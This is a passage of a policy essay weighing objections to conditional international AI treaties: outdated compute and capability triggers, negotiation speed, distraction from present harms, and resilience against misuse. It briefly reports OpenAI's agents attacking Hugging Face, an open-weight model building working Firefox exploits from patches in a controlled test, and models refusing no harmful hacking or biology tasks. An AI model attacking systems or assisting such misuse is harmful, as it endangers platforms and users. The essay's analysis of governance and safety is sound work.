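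This objection depends on the technical claim that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that these models are useful but will not get there because they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The claims about reasoning and planning now look weak. By early 2026 the best models could complete about half of a set of software tasks that would each take a human expert around 12 hours, which is hard to do without some reasoning and planning. LeCun could still be right that superintelligence needs a different design. If so, a treaty that defines its trigger by how companies train language models might not cover it.

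The comparison is a stronger objection to a ban than to a conditional treaty. In 1920, an agreement to restrict some future kind of aircraft would have had almost no effect on aviation until somebody built one. States had already signed an aviation convention in Paris in 1919 that required certificates of airworthiness and licences for pilots flying abroad, and rules of that kind don't depend on the type of engine.

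Aviation authorities could also learn from crashes, which killed people but left others able to improve the rules. Miotti thinks nobody would get a second chance with superintelligence. Anyone who compares it to a jet engine is assuming that people could still fix the rules after a disaster.

### How a trigger goes out of date

LeCun's warning about writing rules for the wrong machine also applies, less strongly, to any trigger based on current measures. A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to achieve the same ability with less compute. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate text from the agreement by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and require advance reports of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Suppose, as an invented example, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability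 every year. After five years, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3 × 10²², and the ban would no longer cover it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. MIRI therefore sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations for this later work. Any further training of models that predate the treaty counts towards this cap. But better prompts and software tools can make a model more useful without any training, so limits on training don't cover these improvements.

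MIRI calls its thresholds guesses and provides a quick way to change them. The head of the treaty's agency could alter a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority would decide. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto.

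This might keep the rules up to date, but states would be agreeing to limits that officials could tighten at short notice. Many would find that harder to accept than an outdated number. The problem Leicht raises would also return with each revision, because governments could reconsider the bargain each time.

Capability triggers avoid some of the problems with using compute but can go out of date even faster. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take human experts, and the model may finish them much faster.

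METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Within a year the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart of these horizons might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

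If negotiators in 2025 had set a trigger at, say, 40 hours, it would have seemed comfortably far away. A year later, nobody could have said with confidence whether AI had reached it.

A trigger could also fire because the evaluators had improved their test. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR revised its tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent and an early GPT-4's fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A state that wanted to avoid a pause could use these uncertainties to dispute whether the trigger had been met.

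METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the measure is usable again for now. But while an evaluator can replace a test that has become too easy whenever it likes, changing a test named in a treaty may require every member's consent.

### How far AI could advance during negotiations

Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, dates the start of serious negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to 1965. States concluded the treaty in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. Five years is quick for a major arms agreement. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks and took another three years to enter into force.

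If the length of task AI can complete doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, task length would grow about sixfold in eighteen months and about 380-fold in five years.

Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR found some abilities still growing exponentially in its November update. It gives the earlier doubling time as four months, close to the 131-day figure.

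| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Growth in eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 380 times | about 6 times |
| 131 days | about 16,000 times | about 18 times |
| 89 days | about 1.5 million times | about 70 times |

The five-year figures are too sensitive to the doubling time to be useful as forecasts. ErnestScribbler found that changing how one treats the human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Changing a 131-day doubling time by 10 percent either way gives growth of anywhere from about 6,500 to 46,000 times over five years, but only about 14 to 25 times over eighteen months. Drafters who can finish quickly therefore have a much better idea of what sort of AI their rules will apply to.

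The calculation also treats longer tasks as if they differed from shorter ones only in length. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 380 gives a little over two years of full-time work, and multiplying it by 16,000 gives more than 90 years. METR has no tasks that long. Most of its tasks also have clear answers, and models do worse when people judge the work as a whole. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

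Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with the companies' own data on real tasks, at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or roughly 22 months at 131 days each. So if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark but lagged behind them, treaty negotiators would gain less than two years. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, negotiators will have considerably longer.

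Growth might instead speed up, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If this forecast is right, a treaty whose negotiation began in December 2026 would enter into force too late even on the eighteen-month schedule, and about four years too late on the NPT's.

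Finally, task length does not measure danger. A model could complete year-long programming projects and remain easy to control, or cause serious harm with a task that takes an afternoon. The calculation is a good argument against writing a number into a treaty and never revising it. But objectors who use it to recommend waiting must explain how governments would negotiate any faster later.

### Starting without the details

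Some treaty advocates answer that negotiations never begin with the details worked out. Countries start trade talks with a general wish to trade more and a list of industries they want to protect, and they learn what the other side will accept as they go. According to this argument, governments need a clear common goal and some prospect of checking compliance to begin, but they can settle exact thresholds and inspection rules later.

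Nuclear diplomacy offers some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control in one step. The Soviet Union proposed a different scheme, and neither was adopted. Governments then dealt with the problem in pieces, banning most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, agreeing the NPT in 1968 and limiting some missiles in 1972. The NPT itself left some details of inspection for each country to negotiate separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

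Robichaud describes the early NPT as weak, more a signal than a barrier. France, China, India and several other countries with nuclear ambitions stayed out. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of items that required safeguards, and they coordinated their controls. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led to stricter inspections, though only for states that volunteered for them. Robichaud concludes that people worried about AI should not despair if the first rules are weak.

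The same history also supports Leicht's argument. Governments negotiated the NPT after seeing what an atomic bomb could do to a city. By then the IAEA had existed for about a decade, and inspectors knew which materials to watch. AI has no comparable agency, and experts still disagree about which kinds of AI work are unsafe. Strengthening the nuclear rules also took decades and followed alarming events, a pace that would be too slow to help much if AI advanced as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect.

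A shared sense of alarm isn't enough to produce firm commitments, as the recent pandemic treaty shows. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed a treaty, but had different ideas about what it should achieve. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines and others stronger supply chains or health systems. The resulting text contains few firm commitments. AI treaty advocates say their own goal, preventing unsafe superintelligence, is much clearer, but the governments that would have to sign don't yet share it. The advocates' argument therefore answers people who say nobody knows what the rules should be, but does little to answer Leicht's objection.

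### Preparing an option without using it

Governments could also build the means to slow AI development before deciding whether to do so, as IFP recommends for the United States. IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to receive at least $84 million a year and to write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. Government and industry would together develop verification technology and build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check. American officials would also use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines.

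Under IFP's guidelines, if AI crossed a threshold, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. IFP does not ask anyone to promise to follow the guidelines. It expects that governments without a plan might do something worse in a panic, and gives a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

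IFP proposes five criteria to keep this preparation worthwhile even if the danger proves small. Policies should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. They should have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. And they should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

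Verification research does well on all five criteria. It is cheap compared with frontier AI development, and it restricts nobody until governments decide to use it. The draft treaties rank in the same order on the third criterion as they did on the burden of preparation, with the Observatory's original proposal doing best and MIRI's drafts worst.

On the fourth criterion, though, a treaty has an advantage over guidelines that nobody has promised to follow. A rival's unused plan gives little reassurance to a company or country thinking of slowing down. IFP's approach puts off the commitment, which avoids Leicht's problem of getting governments to commit early. But at the threshold, states would still have to decide whether they trusted one another enough to slow down. They would have better tools for checking on one another, but perhaps very little time.

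### MIRI's objection to waiting

In a note to its draft treaty, MIRI advises governments against beginning with steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. It thinks this would be too slow because the situation is already out of hand, and it is "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". LeCun wants to see a working design before anyone restricts it, but MIRI fears that the first working design would itself be catastrophic.

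The events of 2026 partly support MIRI's pessimism about whether the evidence will become clear. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how it fit together. If people with that much access can't agree on what is happening, governments may wait a long time for a trigger that everyone accepts. But the attack on Hugging Face and the employees' statement made the problem much more visible to politicians within a few months. Evidence can change what governments are willing to do without settling how dangerous AI is.

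MIRI's argument is strongest against triggers that are set close to the danger, since a late or disputed decision could then be fatal. But restricting AI immediately makes agreement much harder to reach, and MIRI's case for urgency doesn't give the United States or China the incentives that Leicht says they lack. He could be right that governments won't agree before a crisis, even if MIRI is right that a crisis would be too late. MIRI's governance team is also working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps, in case these help.

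## Whether a treaty diverts attention from present harms

Politicians and officials would spend years drafting a treaty, ratifying it and training its inspectors, and they could spend that time on other problems with AI. AI ethics scholars were making a similar objection before anyone had drafted a conditional AI treaty, but they were writing about talk of extinction and calls for a pause, so applying their argument to treaties extends it.

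### The argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper criticising large language models. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that speculation about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they identified as companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few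 hands.

They argue that dramatic predictions take up public and political attention and present AI as an agent with aims of its own. This leads people to ask what AI might do when they should be asking what companies have done. In their view, lawmakers then neglect exploited labour, discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the authors wrote.

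Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has since mocked the idea that AI models "went rogue." "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. After a collapse, she said, people ask who built the bridge so badly. She also told TIME that imagining a sentient machine helps hide the industry's poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

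In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) look for the origins of this way of thinking. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say AGI's builders use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols. MIRI's draft treaty would block much of the work they object to, although they reject the worldview behind the treaty.

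In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) begin with a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say that lawmakers are fixated on this number and that it has no basis in data. They contrast it with the cases of two Black residents of Detroit. Police there arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error.

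The critics returned to the subject in autumn 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, 2026). Five days after that call, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) that policymakers were "falling for what is ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. In November, as Anthropic went public, Bender warned that the money flowing into AI could steer regulators towards speculative dangers (Focal News, *UW's Emily Bender*, 2026).

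### Three claims that need different evidence

The critics often combine three claims: that political attention is limited, that talk of extinction serves AI companies, and that the risks are fictional. A person can believe one without the others. In a 2023 post that Techdirt quoted, Arvind Narayanan called loss of control and similar worries "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

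A critic who argues that attention to extinction crowds out other issues needs evidence about how legislatures spend their time. Evidence about who gains from talk of extinction would come from companies' lobbying and finances. Neither kind of evidence can settle whether the risks are real, which is a technical question.

Bender and Hanna do say that the risks are fictional, and in a passage they quote in their 2026 newsletter, they call the evidence for doomsday scenarios thin or "even nonexistent". That claim was easier to defend when their book came out in 2025. Since then, METR has found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that the book describes AI as it was in 2020. Treaty drafters now have some evidence to cite, though none of it proves that a catastrophe is coming.

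Gebru's bridge comparison holds even if the danger is real. Bridges do collapse, and she points out that their builders need permits. Under the same principle, frontier AI developers would have to show that a model is safe before they build it, which is close to what Miotti and Wasil want from a treaty.

### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, said the 2023 letter promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major FLI donor. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors that their work matters more than anything else. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than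 AI models*, also sees commercial reasons for the calls to slow down, since an expensive race to build ever larger models may not appeal to investors.

These explanations are plausible, but they only partly fit the companies' behaviour. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, which is roughly what Gebru says the industry wants. But Amodei had asked for laws that would force developers to admit outside evaluators, and later for legal speed limits. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and Mark Zuckerberg attacked his rivals for talking about doom, which he would be less likely to do if extinction talk were simply good for business.

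A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Drug companies, for example, profit from fear of diseases that kill people. A company may enjoy the prestige of building something dangerous, but it could lose a great deal of money if a binding treaty led governments to order it to stop. The claim that describing AI as dangerous serves companies is therefore a stronger objection to unenforced statements and voluntary promises than to a treaty that could halt training. A separate objection is that a treaty might protect the largest companies from competitors.

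Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that "AI" has no coherent meaning, and that people who protest against it as if it were a single agent unintentionally reinforce corporate hype and power. On this view, a campaign against superintelligence could strengthen the companies it opposes.

The draft treaties put duties on developers and governments, but these duties mostly concern preventing a disaster, so they would do little for anyone a developer had already harmed. They also would not meet Gebru's demand that companies face liability under existing laws.

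### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a service that finds paid research participants. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

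Participants in the main groups each saw five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

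In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of both about equally. Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

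In one exception, people in the second study who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). In the larger third study, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The published P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study.

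The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a treaty. Participants read five headlines, which is little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and they could rate every harm as serious because the ratings did not compete with one another. But a legislative committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but the results in their article come from the ratings. They measured public concern, which influences a legislature's agenda only indirectly.

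Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. If they are right, treaty campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

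### What legislatures pay attention to

Politicians may respond to extinction warnings more than voters do. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 existential risk from AI had come up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Bender and Hanna's account of the Schumer forum is further evidence that the subject had reached people with power over the agenda.

But that forum was the eighth in a series of nine, and earlier sessions had covered the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Bender and Hanna describe such deepfakes as a present harm at the start of their book. Congress had not passed a comparable law on loss of control by then. In this case, at least, attention to extinction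 did not prevent legislation on a present harm.

The British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and worried about the lack of early warning signs. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI in hiring and policing as well as systemic risks from the most capable models. *WHO and artificial intelligence* cites research by Bory and colleagues, who found that policy documents mix "strong" narratives, such as superintelligence, with "weak" ones about specific applications.

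These examples show that legislatures can deal with both kinds of risk, but not how much more lawmakers would have done about discrimination or labour if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence so far establishes that extinction risk gained political attention, but it doesn't establish that other AI issues lost any. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to compare committee hearings, staff, budgets and bills before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk, such as the one in September 2026.

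A treaty would compete with work on present harms more directly for some resources than for others. Diplomats who negotiate arms agreements would probably not otherwise be enforcing employment law. Government experts who can examine an AI model are scarcer, so a treaty whose audits start before any pause would take more from other work. National leaders also have limited time, and might use a signed treaty as an excuse to do nothing else about AI.

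### Measures that serve both concerns

Treaty advocates can answer that many of the measures they want would also help with present harms. Gebru and colleagues asked in 2023 for rules requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and making them accountable for what their products do. An outside auditor who can see how a company trains its models could look for discrimination or the mistreatment of data workers as well as for signs that a model is hard to control.

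Whether this happens depends on the treaty's details. Evaluators need instructions to look for discrimination and the skills to find it. Compute thresholds also matter. The software that misidentified Williams was almost certainly trained with far less computing power than any of the proposed thresholds, so a treaty's auditors would never have examined it. Similarly, an incident reporting system that covered only escapes from containment would not record a wrongful arrest.

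Secrecy also limits how much audits can help with present harms. Much of the evidence in METR's audit at Anthropic stayed confidential. An audit like that can inform a government about dangerous capabilities, but it does little to help a worker who wants to sue or a journalist investigating where the training data came from. A treaty could require companies to publish findings on working conditions and discrimination even if they keep technical details secret.

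The ethics scholars also want different people to make the decisions. Gebru and colleagues wrote that immigrants under digital surveillance, content moderators with trauma, artists and gig workers should have a say. In November 2026 Bender asked regulators to listen to people living near data centres and workers whose bosses think a machine can replace them. Outside audits alone don't give these people any power. The proposals for a conditional treaty leave most decisions to governments and technical institutes, and *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees of the companies concerned.

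Some activists already combine the two causes. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, includes a photograph of a London march against AI's environmental and social effects, where participants also called for a pause until laws provided safety measures and democratic controls. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urges readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to fear AI and regulate it aggressively. Bender and colleagues are dismayed by such alliances and mock the "Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" warning of an AI apocalypse. An episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk.

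### Waiting for a danger that threatens everyone

Meredith Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others. She argues that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the existing threats don't matter until then. She was discussing the focus on long-term risk, but her objection applies especially well to conditional treaties because a treaty trigger would make that kind of waiting official.

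Advocates can reply that a conditional treaty restricts only what its signatories agree to restrict, so it would not stop a state from banning police use of facial recognition now. Governments wait for the trigger because a pause in frontier development is expensive and hard to reverse. A rule that police must check a facial recognition match before arresting someone is neither, so governments have no such reason to delay it.

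This is a good reply for discrimination and surveillance, since states can regulate them separately. It is weaker for harms that grow with the AI industry. Companies would keep building data centres and concentrating wealth until the treaty was triggered, and by then might be powerful enough to block rules they disliked. MIRI's draft would do more about data centres, because its immediate ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to build them. The draft would also leave existing AI applications in use, including the kind of software that led to Williams's arrest.

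## Whether restricting AI leaves society less resilient

A treaty could also compete with work on defending people against AI. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it keeps dangerous AI out of the wrong hands only until somebody finds a way around the restriction. They argue that a society that has relied on it will then have few other defences.

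Unlike their argument about jobs, their argument about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. They point out that an attacker can use a new model at once, without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

### One chokepoint

Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments could enforce it, at least to some extent, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. A single advance that made training much cheaper could therefore defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defenses.

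AI has a partial equivalent of uranium in the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training requires. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

How much harm a breakthrough in training would do depends on how far behind the unauthorised developers are. Suppose a dangerous ability takes R times as much compute as such a developer can get, and training becomes g times more efficient each year. The developer can reach that ability after about

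log R / log g years

IFP says efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At exactly that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute delays a developer by one year, a hundredfold shortage by two, and a thousandfold shortage by three. A sudden further tenfold gain in efficiency would cut each delay by a year, ending the shortest immediately but leaving two years of the longest. Nonproliferation is therefore brittle when the shortage is small, and much less so when it is large.

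The objection also assumes that restrictions lead governments to neglect other defences. But Kapoor and Narayanan explain the neglect by arguing that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. Restricting a few companies, by contrast, can take a single executive decision and puts the burden on those who create the risk. On this account, governments were neglecting resilience anyway. A treaty might make this worse by giving officials a false sense of security, but rejecting the treaty would not make them better at protecting hospitals.

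Kapoor and Narayanan also think a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts before harm occurs, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A conditional treaty would burden developers, but a legislature could ratify it, and its main restrictions would take effect only after some evidence appeared. By their standard, it would need less justification than an emergency order, although they fear that restrictions would escalate into wider state power.

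### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is cybersecurity. The internet let worms spread through networks and do billions of dollars of damage. The successful response was to make computers harder to attack, without restricting who could use them. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at testing and repairing software.

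Some tools for finding software flaws could have helped attackers but ended up helping defenders more. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would reach each part of the code. Both have been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own systems, and the security industry paid for much of the work.

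Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had a similar experience with language models. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. The comparison with fuzzers is apt here because Mozilla controls the code and can send a repair to every user.

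Finding bugs faster protects users less when attackers can learn from the fixes. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before the finished update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unlike fuzzers, which only find flaws, the model built working attacks, doing so on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each fix can give an attacker another lead, so defenders who find bugs faster also need to deliver updates faster.

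Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. They also concede that the earlier transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Government action might have reduced the harm.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April 2026. In his view GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little sign of unusual harm. In October, a wave of critical flaws came to light, including some in PHP and GitLab, which many websites and software teams depend on. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but is more nervous about it, and accepts that "fine"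 understates the expensive changes ahead. He notes that an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several more steps. A few months without a disaster is mildly reassuring about models like GLM-5.3, but is weak evidence about stronger ones.

### Screening orders for DNA

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI might supply information, but an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at those later steps. They can require companies that make DNA to screen orders, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

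These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and regardless of which model. This matters because built-in safeguards vary between models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, refused none of the hacking tasks in its tests, and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

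The comparison with software no longer holds when screening fails, because Mozilla can send out an update, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus so quickly. IFP thinks attackers have a massive advantage in biology. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders are held back more by physical limits such as manufacturing capacity, where AI helps less. IFP acknowledges that experts dispute how much AI would help a novice, and that studies up to mid-2025 had not found a significant effect. Models have since kept improving on every biology benchmark, including those that test the know-how for troubleshooting laboratory work.

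Screening is also a chokepoint. An attacker can get around it by finding one supplier that doesn't screen, much as someone can get around nonproliferation by obtaining an unrestricted model. IFP therefore recommends further defences. The US would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients. It would also stockpile respirators, keep factories ready to make medical countermeasures, and run large trials of technologies that clean indoor air. These defences would also help in a natural pandemic, but they would take time to build.

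### How long restriction delays access

How much time restrictions can gain depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with publicly available closed ones on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

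The lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to an October estimate by Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their index, slightly below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos is only roughly right on this measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had meanwhile reached 171, but caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

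It is hard to tell whether open-weight models' lag behind the frontier is shrinking. In the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In general ability, however, Epoch AI measured a lag of about three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer average for early 2026.

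The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GLM-5.3 even beat two of the summer's leading closed models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

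Defenders can have a longer head start than these figures show, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release. If the developer had given software makers private access two months earlier, their head start would have been two months longer. Open developers can also stage their releases. Axios reported that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments.

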